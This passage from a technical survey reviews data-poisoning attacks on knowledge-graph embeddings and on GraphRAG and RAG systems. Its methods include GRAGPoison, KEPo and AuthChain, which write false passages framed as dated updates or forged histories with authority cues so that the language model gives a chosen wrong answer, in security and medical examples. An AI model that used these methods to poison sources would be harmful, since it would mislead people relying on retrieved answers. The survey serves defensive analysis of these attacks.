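| YAGO3-10, ConvE | 41.2 | 38.4 | 31.9 | 83.0 | 54.8 |
| WN18, DistMult | 93.1 | 91.1 | 77.9 | 90.4 | 72.7 |
| WN18, ConvE | 93.3 | 90.1 | 79.1 | 89.7 | 78.4 |

The largest drop, 50.7 percentage points, was on facts that were close calls. Across all facts in the same graph, DistMult lost 10.1 points, and random additions alone account for about two of those.

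For each target, the strongest version of CRIAGE either lowers the true fact's score or raises the score of the closest competing false fact. Raising the false fact's score usually worked better. Pezeshkpour and colleagues explain that a true fact often has other triples supporting it, while a false fact has no existing evidence to keep its score from changing.

### Finding the triples behind a prediction

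Instance attribution comes from research on explaining models. It identifies the training examples that most influenced a given prediction. Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods*, turned this into an attack: find the triple that contributes most to a prediction, then delete it. (The same scores can also help an auditor find facts that deserve checking.)

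They compared three ways to measure influence:

- Instance similarity compares the vectors of the training triple and the target. For DistMult, a triple's vector is the list of products hᵢrᵢtᵢ before they are added up.
- Gradient similarity asks whether the two triples would push the model's parameters in the same direction during training.
- Influence functions estimate how the parameters would change if the training triple were missing, and what that would do to the target.

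To add a triple, the attack copies the most influential triple and replaces one of its entities with the most dissimilar entity in the graph. The new triple keeps the relation and the other entity, so it should weaken the original's influence.

Bhardwaj and colleagues used what has become the standard protocol, in which they trained a model on the original graph, chose the edits, applied them and trained a new model with the same settings. They used WN18RR and FB15k-237, versions of the earlier benchmarks that leave out inverse relations because these made some test facts too easy to infer. For each model, they selected 100 test facts that the model ranked first, so MRR starts at 1.00, and made one edit per fact. The table compares random edits near the target with the best of the seven attribution measures they tried. ComplEx is a variant of DistMult that uses complex numbers.

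| Graph and model | Random deletion | Chosen deletion | Random addition | Chosen addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WN18RR, DistMult | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| WN18RR, ComplEx | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| WN18RR, ConvE | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| WN18RR, TransE | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| FB15k-237, DistMult | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| FB15k-237, ComplEx | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
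| FB15k-237, ConvE | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| FB15k-237, TransE | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.71 |

Deleting triples from WN18RR had by far the strongest effect. An entity in WN18RR appears in about four training triples on average, compared with about 38 in FB15k-237, so deleting one can remove most of the support for a prediction. On most models, simple similarity measures did as well as influence functions, which require more computation, so a capable attacker would not need much computing power.

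The figures for FB15k-237 overstate the damage from the edits. Random edits near the targets lowered MRR to between 0.61 and 0.74. Deleting triples at random from anywhere in the graph had almost the same effect, even though 100 deletions are less than 0.04 percent of the training data. Most of this drop probably comes from retraining, because the targets were facts that one trained model happened to rank first, and a second training run would not rank all of them first even on an unchanged graph. The damage from the attacker's choice of edits is therefore closer to the gap between the random and chosen columns, which is about 0.1 for deletions and 0.06 or less for additions. That gap is still a slight overestimate, because the chosen columns show the best of seven measures.

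The study also reran the two earlier attacks. Zhang and colleagues' deletion method was the strongest attack against TransE on WN18RR, reducing MRR to 0.54, but did little better than random edits against DistMult and ComplEx. CRIAGE's additions were no better than random against DistMult on FB15k-237, and its calculation failed on ConvE. The comparison differed from the original experiments in its benchmarks and in letting every method edit triples connected to either the subject or the object of the target. Still, an attack that works well in one study can lose most of its advantage in another.

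### Raising a decoy

A target triple also falls in the ranking if a rival rises above it. *Poisoning Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Relation Inference Patterns* (Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that raises a rival, or decoy, by exploiting patterns that embedding models learn. The attacker does not add the decoy itself, because the usual test skips triples already in the graph and would not count it as a rival.

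Suppose the decoy is (DLL Injection, mitigated by, User Training). Three patterns could support it:

- Symmetry: some relations, such as "is married to", hold in both directions. The attacker adds the reverse triple, (User Training, mitigated by, DLL Injection).
- Inversion: one relation can be the reverse of another, as "mitigates" is of "mitigated by". The attacker adds (User Training, mitigates, DLL Injection).
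- Composition: two relations in sequence can imply a third. The attacker adds two triples that lead from DLL Injection to User Training through another entity.

The symmetry triple is nonsense to a human reader, but DistMult gives it the same score as the decoy. Training the model on the symmetry triple therefore raises the decoy's score too.

The targets were all test facts that the model originally ranked in the top ten. The table shows MRR on WN18RR for the most damaging version of each attack.

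| Model | No attack | Random additions | Inversion | Composition | Symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| ComplEx | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| ConvE | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| TransE | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

Symmetry was the most effective pattern in every test on both benchmarks. Its advantage was smaller on FB15k-237, where it reduced ConvE's MRR from 0.61 to 0.51, compared with 0.56 after random additions. Inversion had little to exploit because both benchmarks exclude inverse relations. When Bhardwaj and colleagues tested WN18, which includes inverse relations, inversion was the most effective attack on ComplEx.

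The composition attack backfired on TransE, raising the targets' MRR from 0.36 to 0.53. TransE represents two relations in sequence by adding their vectors, and the extra examples of this pattern seem to have improved its predictions in general, for both decoys and targets. One version of the symmetry attack also helped TransE. An attacker who chose the wrong pattern could therefore make the model rank the facts they meant to suppress higher.

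The experiment made few edits per target, but it attacked more than a thousand facts at once. With one decoy for the subject and one for the object of each target, the symmetry attack could add as many as 2,700 or so triples to WN18RR, roughly 3 percent of its training data. An attacker interested in one fact would need to add only two triples, but this experiment does not show how well two would work alone.

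### Attacks on security and medical graphs

The benchmarks above test predictions of single missing links. An analyst is more likely to ask a question with several conditions, such as how to mitigate malware that targets a certain program and launches a certain kind of attack. Some embedding models answer these questions by starting from the known entities, applying each relation in turn and combining the results into one vector. They then return the entities closest to that vector as answers.

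Xi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, built an attack called ROAR on such systems. The attacker picks a pattern, for example any question about mitigating a vulnerability in Google Chrome, and an answer that should appear whenever a question contains it. ROAR works in four steps:

1. The attacker builds a substitute graph from public sources and trains a model on it.
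2. They calculate how the vectors around the pattern would have to move for matching questions to lead to the chosen answer, while other questions keep their correct answers.
3. They search for new facts that would move the vectors in that direction. Each fact must be plausible in type, which means that its relation already links entities of the same two categories.
4. They place these facts in sources that feed the real graph.

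ROAR can also mislead the person querying the graph. For example, a malware author can add behaviour that an analyst will notice and include in the query. This changes the query but not the graph, so its effect needs to be reported separately from the effect of graph edits. The table shows how often the attacker's answer appeared among the top five answers.

| Graph and question | Before the attack | False facts alone | Misled questions alone | Both |
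|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security: vulnerability | 5% | 55% | 63% | 71% |
| Security: mitigation | 4% | 59% | 70% | 72% |
| Medical: diagnosis | 2% | 37% | 42% | 52% |
| Medical: treatment | 10% | 86% | 94% | 97% |

The security graph had about 996,000 facts and the medical graph about 5.6 million. The combined attack came close to its best results with 50 to 100 false facts and one or two misleading details per question. Adding 200 false facts weakened the attack, apparently because they interfered with one another. The attack barely affected questions outside the pattern.

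The treatment result came from promoting throat lozenges for questions that mention a sore throat. Lozenges ranked low before the attack, but they are hardly a dangerous recommendation. Suppressing correct treatments was harder than promoting a chosen one. With false facts alone, the share of treatment questions with a correct answer in the top five fell only from 78 to 68 percent. Each treatment in the graph is linked to about 16 diagnoses on average, which may give the correct answer other support. Questions with more conditions were also harder to attack, because every condition limits the possible answers.

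Xi and colleagues also varied what the attacker knows. By default, the attacker's substitute graph contained 70 percent of the security facts or half of the medical ones. The attack weakened sharply when this overlap fell below about 50 percent for security and 30 percent for medicine. When the attacker trained a different type of model from the target's, false facts still raised the chosen treatment's top-five rate, but by 50 percentage points instead of 76. For vulnerability questions, the gain fell from 50 points to 14.

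Xi and colleagues deleted suspicious facts, the ones that fitted worst with the model's vectors. Deleting 30 percent of the graph instead of 10 percent reduced the success of false facts on vulnerability questions by 23 points. But deleting 30 percent also reduced the share of correct answers to ordinary vulnerability questions from 100 to 72 percent.

*Poisoning medical knowledge using large language models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that starts from false text rather than the ready-made facts used in ROAR. A language model called Scorpius writes a false abstract linking a chosen drug to a chosen disease. The researchers added its output to a collection of about 3.8 million real papers from which software builds a biomedical graph. For 71.3 percent of the tested drug–disease pairs, one abstract was enough to raise the drug's rank from the top 1,000 to the top ten.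 The attacker needs no access to the graph, only a way to get an abstract into the literature that the software reads. However, the result concerns a drug's rank, and a researcher who opened the source would find only one paper behind the claim.

### Newer models that also read text

The models discussed so far learn an entity's vector only from its links. Many newer systems also use text, such as a product description or a paper's abstract. A graph neural network, which updates each node's vector using those of its neighbours, can start from vectors that a language model derived from this text. The information from the text can then offset some of the effect of false links.

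Ma, Wang and Yan (2026), in *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?*, tested 24 such systems on three citation graphs and a graph of products bought together. They compared these with the same networks using older text features, such as word counts. In one test, the attacker changed up to five links per targeted node. In the citation graph of recent computer science papers, this left a standard graph neural network with 56.4 percent accuracy using the older features and 67.5 percent using the best language-model features. Part of that gap existed before the attack. Relative to its accuracy without the attack, the network lost 17.7 percent with the older features and 13.2 percent with the language-model features.

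In Cora, a smaller citation graph, one type of network lost 37.0 percent of its accuracy with features from an OpenAI embedding model, compared with 33.4 percent with the older features. The attacker did not know which system they were attacking, so the edits were not designed to overcome the text features. Ma and colleagues did more damage by changing both the links and the text than by changing either alone.

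In all these tests, the systems assigned nodes to categories, such as a paper's research field. Ma and colleagues expect the results to carry over to other tasks because the networks work the same way, but they did not test link prediction. A paper's description may be enough to identify its field, but a disease's description may not mention which drug treats it. The protection could therefore be weaker when the missing fact is not in the text.

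### From benchmark to working graph

WN18RR has about 41,000 entities and FB15k-237 about 15,000, far fewer than a working graph such as SPOKE. These attacks depend on the facts near the target, so size alone does not protect a graph, and the number of facts about an entity matters more. Large graphs often contain both hubs and obscure entities with very few links, and the results on WN18RR suggest that the obscure entities are most at risk. An average over all test facts can hide their greater risk.

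The four basic attacks also assume that the attacker can read the training graph and the trained model's vectors. Such an attacker could be an insider, or an outsider if an operator publishes both. ROAR relaxes this assumption, but Xi and colleagues made each substitute graph by deleting facts at random from the real one. An attacker who assembled a graph from public sources would probably get different names for the same entities, outdated facts and gaps concentrated in certain subjects. ROAR's results with 50 percent overlap may therefore overstate how well an outsider's attack would work.

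Deletions have the strongest results, but they usually require write access to the graph. Additions did much less damage in the attribution experiments, and they can also be implausible. Pezeshkpour and colleagues noticed that CRIAGE mostly links an object to a subject and relation that suit another kind of entity, to change the object's apparent type. A database that checks types on entry could reject many of these triples, along with reversed ones such as (User Training, mitigated by, DLL Injection). ROAR's false facts would pass a type check by design.

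The standard protocol retrains the model from scratch right after the edits, with no other changes to the graph. An operator might retrain only every few months, and by then editors may have removed the false triple or added true ones that outweigh it. Other operators keep the existing vectors and adjust them as new facts arrive, which could make the effect of an edit larger or smaller. Bhardwaj and colleagues' random baselines show how much rankings can change between training runs. An attacker who sees only the finished model would have trouble telling whether an edit had worked.

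## False passages in graphs built from text

An attacker who can add documents to a GraphRAG collection can change its graph without access to the database. Unlike in plain RAG, the language model that builds the graph must first extract the false claim from the document, and the retriever must then rank it above competing facts. These steps weaken attacks written for plain RAG, but researchers have since designed attacks that exploit them.

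### From documents to an answer

Liang and colleagues describe how Microsoft GraphRAG builds its graph and answers from it. Building takes four steps:

1. The system splits the documents into chunks. LightRAG's default is 1,200 tokens per chunk, where a token is a word or part of a word.
2. A language model reads each chunk, lists the entities and relations in it, and writes a short description of each.
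3. If several chunks mention the same entity, the system merges their descriptions.
4. A clustering algorithm groups closely linked entities into communities, and the language model writes a summary of each community.

The nodes and links of this graph are pieces of text, unlike the vectors in the previous section, so a false fact can affect answers as soon as the system indexes it, without retraining.

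The system has two ways of searching the graph. Global search answers broad questions, such as what the main themes of a collection are, from the community summaries. Local search answers questions about particular entities, and it uses three rankings:

- Entities rank by the similarity between the question and their descriptions.
- Relations qualify if they involve at least one selected entity. Those with both ends among the selected entities come first. Within each group, relations whose endpoints have higher degrees rank higher.
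- Communities rank by how many of the selected entities they contain.

The top items from each ranking go into the prompt, along with chunks of the original text. In the tests by Liang and colleagues, the limits were five entities, five relations and 3,000 tokens in total.

Ranking by degree favours facts about well-established entities. An attacker who writes a document can manipulate this ranking by adding sentences that link an entity to others, which raises its degree.

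### Why attacks on plain RAG lose strength

The usual baseline is the attack in *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025). The retriever must fetch a false passage for the target question, and the passage must then lead the language model to the attacker's answer. An attacker who cannot inspect the retriever can get the passage fetched by including the question in it, and can have a language model write the rest. With five false passages per question in a collection of millions of texts, the attack succeeded about 90 percent of the time. *PoisonedRAG* also reports success rates of 70 to 87 percent against more advanced RAG designs, one of which evaluates the material it retrieves.

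Liang and colleagues ran this attack on plain RAG and two graph systems, with five passages of up to 30 tokens per question. They used about 300 questions in each of four subjects. MuSiQue is a public set of multi-hop general-knowledge questions. The table shows attack success rates from the October 2025 version of the paper. The April 2025 version has different figures for the cyber-security questions.

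| Questions | Plain RAG | Microsoft GraphRAG | LightRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 88.4% | 57.6% | 59.6% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 61.9% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 56.8% |
| Cyber-security | 97.4% | 68.4% | 63.2% |

Liang and colleagues give two reasons for the drop. First, the language model may leave the false claim out of the graph during extraction, and when a chunk contains both the true and the false version, it tends to write an accurate description. Second, a passage claiming that User Training mitigates Stuxnet creates an entity with a single link, and that link ranks below relations between better-connected entities. Both explanations follow from the system's design, but the experiment did not measure them separately.

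*KEPo* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) adds a third reason. A question copied into a passage contains no complete fact to extract. The false answer that follows has few ties to the rest of the graph and often ends up in a small, isolated community that the retriever ranks low.

### One false relation for several questions

GRAGPoison, the attack that Liang and colleagues designed for graphs, targets the relations needed to answer a question rather than the answer itself. The attacker has a list of target questions but cannot see the documents or the graph. The attacker uses a language model to work through each question step by step and guess which relations the answer requires.

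The attacker then looks for the smallest set of relations that affects every question. This is the set cover problem, which is hard to solve exactly, so GRAGPoison uses a greedy method. It picks the relation that the most questions share, removes those questions from the list and repeats. Suppose the four target questions are how to mitigate Stuxnet, how to mitigate Duqu, how to mitigate BlackEnergy and how to detect Stuxnet. The relation between DLL Injection and its mitigation affects the first three, so the method picks it first. A second relation, such as the one from Stuxnet to DLL Injection, covers the remaining question.

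For each chosen relation, the attacker writes a competing one. To replace (Stuxnet, uses, DLL Injection), the attacker might write (Stuxnet, uses, Process Hollowing), which names another technique of the same kind. The language model could detect a bare contradiction, so in the passage the attacker presents the false relation as a later update, dates the change, states that the old relation no longer holds and gives a reason.

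Finally, the attacker adds supporting entities, five by default, and links each one to both ends of the false relation. This raises the degree of both endpoints and fills their community with entities that the retriever is likely to select. The table shows the effect in the malware graph from the first section. It adds up the degrees of each relation's two endpoints, assuming that the retriever has selected both.

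| Relation | No attack | One isolated false claim | GRAGPoison with five supporting entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet – DLL Injection | 8 | 9 | 14 |
| DLL Injection – Behavior Prevention on Endpoint | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Stuxnet – User Training (false) | – | 5 | – |
| Stuxnet – Process Hollowing (false) | – | – | 15 |
| Stuxnet – each supporting entity (false) | – | – | 11 |
| Process Hollowing – each supporting entity (false) | – | – | 8 |

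The isolated claim ranks last, but with GRAGPoison the false relation ranks first and the true mitigation link ranks last. If the retriever selects two or more of the supporting entities, the mitigation link falls outside the top five relations and the language model never receives it as a relation, though the original text may still contain it.

The next table shows success rates against Microsoft GraphRAG when GPT-4o wrote the false text. The last column gives the average number of questions that each poisoned relation affected.

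| Questions | PoisonedRAG | GRAGPoison | Questions per poisoned relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 57.6% | 89.2% | 3.4 |
| Geography | 59.3% | 76.1% | 3.4 |
| Medicine | 58.9% | 75.8% | 3.2 |
| Cyber-security | 68.4% | 96.4% | 2.3 |

Results on LightRAG were similar, and the attack worked on 87.8 percent of 130 three-hop MuSiQue questions. Llama 3.1-8B, a small model that anyone can download, wrote text that worked nearly as well on medicine and cyber-security but only 58.7 percent of the time on geography. It more often misidentified the entities and relations behind a question.

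Sharing relations also saves text, though less than the 68 percent saving over PoisonedRAG reported in the paper's introduction. In the detailed results, GRAGPoison used about 105 tokens per geography question and PoisonedRAG used 154, so GRAGPoison used 68 percent as much text, a saving of 32 percent. The saving was under 20 percent on the other three sets. An attacker whose target questions had no relations in common would lose this advantage.

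### Which parts of the attack matter

Liang and colleagues removed parts of GRAGPoison one at a time. For these tests they let the attacker see the graph, which gave an average success rate of 88.5 percent. The table shows the average drop in success rate in percentage points.

| Part removed | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Date placing the change after the original fact | 18.3 |
| Reason for the change | 11.6 |
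| Statement that the old relation no longer holds | 7.0 |
| Choice of a similar entity as the replacement | 5.2 |
| Spreading the passages across different chunks | 4.2 |

The date may work so well because it falls after the language model's training data ends, so the model has no knowledge of its own that contradicts the claim. The effect of removing the date varied widely by subject, with a drop of 32.9 points on cyber-security but only 4.9 on medicine, where the explicit denial and the reason mattered more. Malware can plausibly change its technique after an update, but a disease's symptoms do not usually change on a particular date.

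Supporting relations had a larger effect than any of these. Increasing their number from zero to three improved success by 40 to 60 percent, depending on the subject, but going from five to ten added only about 1 percent.

These results come from small, sparse graphs. The MuSiQue graph had 1,876 entities and 823 relations, an average degree of about 0.9. The densest of the four, the medical graph, averaged about 1.5. An entity with six links is a hub in such a graph, so five supporting entities are enough to raise a false relation to the top. In the full MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, where DLL Injection has more than 60 users, the same five would leave the false relation far below the true one. Success on MuSiQue fell only from 92.5 to 89.2 percent when the system indexed the whole collection instead of a quarter of it. However, even the full collection produced a small graph, so the test gives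 little evidence about dense ones.

Liang and colleagues also tested a simple countermeasure, labeling every passage with a trustworthiness rating. Passages from questionable sources got three out of five and clean passages got five. The labels reduced the attack's success rate on MuSiQue from 89.2 to 45.7 percent, whereas rewording the questions lowered the success rate by at most 2.9 points on any subject.

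The label test shows that a language model can use information about sources, but not how to obtain reliable labels. The researchers already knew which passages were false, while a real operator would have to rate sources without that knowledge. An attacker might also publish through a highly rated source, such as a respected wiki. Even with accurate labels, nearly half of the responses were wrong.

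### Questions that were already wrong

In their main experiments, Liang and colleagues count any wrong answer as a successful attack, even if the system would have answered incorrectly without the attack. The success rates may therefore be too high. The paper does not report the system's accuracy on the target questions before the attack.

The inflation is probably modest for GRAGPoison. The injected relation appeared in 91.9 percent of MuSiQue responses, and 89.2 percent of responses were wrong, so most of the errors involved the false fact. The attack also did almost as well when it aimed for a chosen answer, which a system that was simply bad at these questions would be unlikely to give so often.

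When Llama wrote the PoisonedRAG passages, only 34.7 percent of the geography answers were wrong. If false passages rarely turn a wrong answer into a right one, the system cannot have been wrong on much more than a third of these questions without them.

The comparison between plain RAG and GraphRAG is more doubtful. Liang and colleagues generated questions by following paths through GraphRAG's graph, so GraphRAG should be good at answering them. Plain RAG is weaker at connecting facts from different documents and may have failed more of these questions even without an attack. Some of the fall from 88.4 to 57.6 percent on MuSiQue could therefore reflect GraphRAG's better answers in general rather than resistance to false text. The success rates for PoisonedRAG are also identical whether the paper counts any wrong answer or only the attacker's chosen one, which is possible only if every wrong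 response gave the chosen answer or the paper reports the same count twice.

Chen and colleagues avoid most of this problem by also reporting the success rate for only the questions that the system answered correctly before the attack. By this measure, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 82.5 percent of MuSiQue questions with plain RAG and on 46.4 percent with local search in a graph. This gap is larger than in the earlier study and supports the claim that graphs weaken the attack.

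### A forged history

Chen and colleagues designed an attack called Knowledge Evolution Poison (KEPo). Like GRAGPoison, it presents a false fact as newer than the true one, but it also invents the steps between the two. The attacker can query the system and see its answers, but not its documents or graph.

The attacker asks the system the target question and takes the true fact, with a date if possible, from the answer. A language model then writes a passage that presents a short history in five parts: an invented earlier state of knowledge, a transition to the true fact, the true fact, a transition away from it, and the false fact. The passage cites authoritative-sounding sources. Because the passage repeats the true fact, the language model that builds the graph is likely to link the false entities to ones already in the graph.

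Chen and colleagues justify the design with perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. For a text Y of n tokens that follows a text X, they define it as:

C-PPL(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/n)

Suppose a false statement of 20 tokens has a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ when it follows the true fact. Its perplexity is 10^(40/20), or 100. If a 20-token transition with a probability of 10⁻³⁰ is placed between them and makes the false statement almost certain, the transition and the statement together have 40 tokens and a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. Their perplexity is then 10^(30/40), or about 5.6.

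The argument has two weaknesses. First, some of the improvement comes from length alone. Even if the transition were as improbable as the bare false statement, averaging over 40 tokens would reduce the perplexity to 10. Second, the retriever ranks by similarity, degree and community, not by perplexity. At most, the calculation might explain why a language model accepts the passage when it builds the graph or writes an answer.

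The experiments are better evidence for the design. On questions about works of fiction, KEPo succeeded 63.3 percent of the time against LightRAG's local search. Its success rate fell to 45.4 percent without the path from the invented earlier state to the true fact, and to 46.5 percent without the path from the true fact to the false one. It was 36.6 percent without either path, almost the same as PoisonedRAG's 36.8 percent.

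A second version of KEPo attacks several questions at once. It picks false passages with similar target answers and finds the entity with the highest degree in each. It then invents relations between these entities to create one large false community instead of several small ones. This usually added only a point or two to the success rate.

The next table shows how often each attack succeeded on questions that the system had answered correctly beforehand. The rates are averages over three sets: MuSiQue, the questions about fiction and questions about medical guidelines. CorruptRAG comes from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which targets plain RAG and limits the attacker to one passage per question. Nano-GraphRAG is a simplified copy of Microsoft GraphRAG, which Chen and colleagues used because the original is expensive to run. HippoRAG 2 is another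 graph-based system.

| Attack | Plain RAG | Nano-GraphRAG, local | Nano-GraphRAG, global | LightRAG, local | HippoRAG 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 78.3% | 31.5% | 8.3% | 30.7% | 42.6% |
| CorruptRAG | 78.4% | 52.1% | 18.7% | 49.9% | 47.3% |
| GRAGPoison | 74.3% | 48.6% | 9.2% | 47.2% | 41.5% |
| KEPo, separate passages | 77.7% | 63.1% | 27.1% | 60.6% | 58.8% |
| KEPo, linked passages | 79.0% | 63.5% | 27.8% | 62.3% | 60.3% |

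KEPo has the highest average on every graph system, but much of its lead over GRAGPoison comes from the fiction and medical questions. On MuSiQue with nano-GraphRAG's local search, GRAGPoison reached 77.8 percent and KEPo 79.6 percent. GRAGPoison may also have been at a disadvantage because Chen and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description and gave it one text per question, whereas the original used eight short passages for each relation. PoisonedRAG kept its usual five passages and still did worst in most of the graph tests.

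Global search was harder to attack than local search. Chen and colleagues explain that a few false passages can't dominate a summary of a whole community, but their ranking data complicate this explanation. On medical questions in LightRAG, false text reached the top ten results 78.2 percent of the time with global search and 69.1 percent with local search. Yet KEPo succeeded only 42.5 percent of the time with global search, compared with 57.4 percent with local search. In that system at least, global search's greater resistance must come from how the language model used the results.

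Most of the effort in an attack like KEPo goes into writing the text, and little is needed. Success levelled off at about 100 words per passage, and text from Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, worked almost as well in local search as text from GPT-4o. Changing the model that writes LightRAG's answers also made little difference. With four alternatives, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1-8B, success on the fiction questions in local search stayed between 62.9 and 64.0 percent. These models are now more than a year old, so current ones may respond differently. Chen and colleagues tried three defences: rewording the question, telling the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, and filtering suspicious phrases. None reduced success by more than 0.6 points.

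### A single document

Attackers can also make each false document more convincing. *One Shot Dominance* (2025) introduces AuthChain, an attack on plain RAG that adds one document per question. A language model identifies what the question asks for, which entities it names and how they are connected. It then writes a document that covers all these links and ends at the false answer, so that the RAG system needs no other source. A second model checks for missing links and requests revisions, and a third adds endorsements from relevant institutions and recent dates.

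The test used six language models and 100 questions from each of three public sets. Both attacks used one false document per question, and the table gives averages across the models. The retrieval column shows how often AuthChain's document was among the five that the system fetched.

| Questions | AuthChain retrieved | PoisonedRAG success | AuthChain success |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 98% | 59.5% | 87.0% |
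| MS-MARCO | 91% | 44.8% | 81.5% |
| Natural Questions | 94% | 56.2% | 77.8% |

AuthChain's advantage over PoisonedRAG was in persuasion rather than retrieval, since the system fetched PoisonedRAG's document slightly more often. Using either of AuthChain's two main parts alone, the complete chain of evidence or the signs of authority, made the attack about 18 points less effective on average.

Another experiment in *One Shot Dominance* tested whether signs of authority could override facts that the language model already knew. It used 118 questions that GPT-3.5 could answer without retrieval and mixed false documents with correct ones. Even with three correct documents for every false one, GPT-4o gave the false answer 46.1 percent of the time when the false document claimed institutional support, compared with 2.5 percent when it made no such claim.

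The attack weakened in more demanding settings. After three rounds of related conversation, its success rate with GPT-3.5 fell from 74–90 percent to 54–61 percent. Two defences that make the model reason about conflicting sources reduced average success rates to 29–46 percent. All these figures may be too high, because they rely on the kind of text matching that Dahal and Xiong found to overcount successful attacks.

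The AuthChain paper does not test its attack on a graph. The attack's document names the entities in a question and states how they relate, which should suit a model that extracts triples. But much of the document's persuasive force comes from its wording, and merging descriptions or summarising communities could remove an institution's name or a date. If chunks of the original text also go into the prompt, as they do in Microsoft GraphRAG, the persuasive wording could still reach the model that writes the answer.

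### Does a graph make RAG safer?

The four attacks make different demands on the attacker, and all of them require a way to add text to the collection.

| Attack | What the attacker must know | False text | A success is |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, as run by Liang and colleagues | The question | Five short passages per question | Any wrong answer |
| GRAGPoison | A list of questions, preferably with relations in common | Eight short passages per relation, or about 105 to 133 tokens per question | Any wrong answer, or the chosen answer in a separate test |
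| KEPo | The question and the system's current answer | One passage of about 100 words per question | A response that supports the chosen answer, according to a language model used as a judge |
| AuthChain | The question | One document per question | The chosen answer appears in the response |

Both studies that compared graph-based RAG with plain RAG found that a graph protects against false text written for plain RAG. The result holds when questions the system already answered wrong before the attack are left out. The protection is much weaker against text that imitates an update to an existing fact and builds links around it. On MuSiQue, GRAGPoison, an attack of this kind, had a success rate of 77.8 percent against local search in a graph and 79.4 percent against plain RAG.

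A graph still seems to make a difference to an attacker who prepares for it. In the comparison by Chen and colleagues, every attack did worse on average against every graph system than against plain RAG. KEPo fell from about 78 percent against plain RAG to about 60 percent with local search and 27 percent with nano-GraphRAG's global search. An attack can also succeed without being designed for graphs. CorruptRAG was written for plain RAG, yet its average was higher than GRAGPoison's on all the graph systems. A preregistered comparison by He also found a graph attack weaker than a text attack, with 22 successes in 150 compared with 33. However, this version of the graph attack left out the strongest part of GRAGPoison's wording, the claim of a later update.

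The subject of the questions affected the results as much as the choice of attack. With nano-GraphRAG's local search, GRAGPoison succeeded on 77.8 percent of MuSiQue questions and 29.4 percent of medical ones. Operators therefore can't use a public benchmark's success rate to estimate the rate for their own collection.

One false relation can affect several questions, so an operator who discovers one wrong answer would need to check every other question that depends on the same relation. The graph can help by showing which entities are linked to the false relation, but only if the operator can trace that relation back to the passage it came from.

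## Edits that break the structure a retriever depends on

An attacker can make a graph-based system lose an answer without adding a competing claim, by cutting a link, splitting one entity into two, or changing the stored scores that guide a search. Some of the attacks below also insert false content, but all of them use the graph's structure, either to choose where an edit will do the most damage or to cause the damage itself.

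### A cut link and a split entity

In the malware graph from the first section, deleting the mitigation link disconnects all three pieces of malware from their remedy. Splitting the DLL Injection entity in two has the same effect. Suppose a language model extracted the graph from a report that describes DLL injection in one paragraph and says in the next that endpoint software can block "it". The model can work out what "it" refers to, but if an attacker replaces "it" with a vaguer phrase, the model may create a new entity, Code Loading, and attach the mitigation to that instead. The resulting triple is still roughly true, but no path leads to it from any of the malware.

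| | Original | Mitigation link cut | DLL Injection split in two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entities | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Links | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Original links that remain | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Jaccard similarity of links | 1 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Mitigation questions with a path to the answer | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Jaccard similarity is the number of links two graphs share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The split graph and the original share 6 of their 8 distinct links, so their similarity is 0.75.

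### Small changes to the source text

Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*, tested an attack that tries to split entities throughout a graph. The attacker can make small edits to a trusted source, such as a Wikipedia page, but cannot see the graph that a system builds from it. The Universal Knowledge Poisoning Attack, or UKPA, uses a language model to process the text one chunk at a time:

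1. The model finds the words that refer to the same entity, such as a name and the pronouns that follow it.
2. It writes alternative versions of the chunk in which these references are less clear, changing as little as possible.
3. It extracts entities and relations from each version. A formula scores the version by how far these differ from the original's.
4. The version with the highest score replaces the original chunk.

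The attack lowered the accuracy of Microsoft GraphRAG from 95 to 50 percent and that of LightRAG from 90 to 45 percent. Replacing words with synonyms, regardless of what they referred to, left both systems at 85 percent. Wen and colleagues wrote only 20 to 30 questions per document, and all these accuracies are multiples of 5 percent, so each 45-point drop may represent nine questions out of 20.

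The attack changed 32 words in *The Little Prince* and 60 in Wikipedia's article on the Russo-Ukrainian War. Wen and colleagues put both changes at under 0.05 percent of the text, but their totals look wrong. They count 94,496 words in *The Little Prince*, which has about 17,000 in English, so they probably counted characters. The change would be about 0.2 percent of the book's words, which is still small.

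They also compared the graphs before and after the attack. The number of original links remaining is calculated here from the retention rates they report.

| System and document | Entities, before and after | Links, before and after | Original links that remain | Jaccard similarity of links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft GraphRAG, war article | 347, 327 | 379, 390 | 105 | 0.158 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, *The Little Prince* | 104, 97 | 119, 121 | 42 | 0.212 |
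| LightRAG, war article | 436, 405 | 388, 378 | 56 | 0.079 |
| LightRAG, *The Little Prince* | 163, 131 | 175, 167 | 41 | 0.136 |

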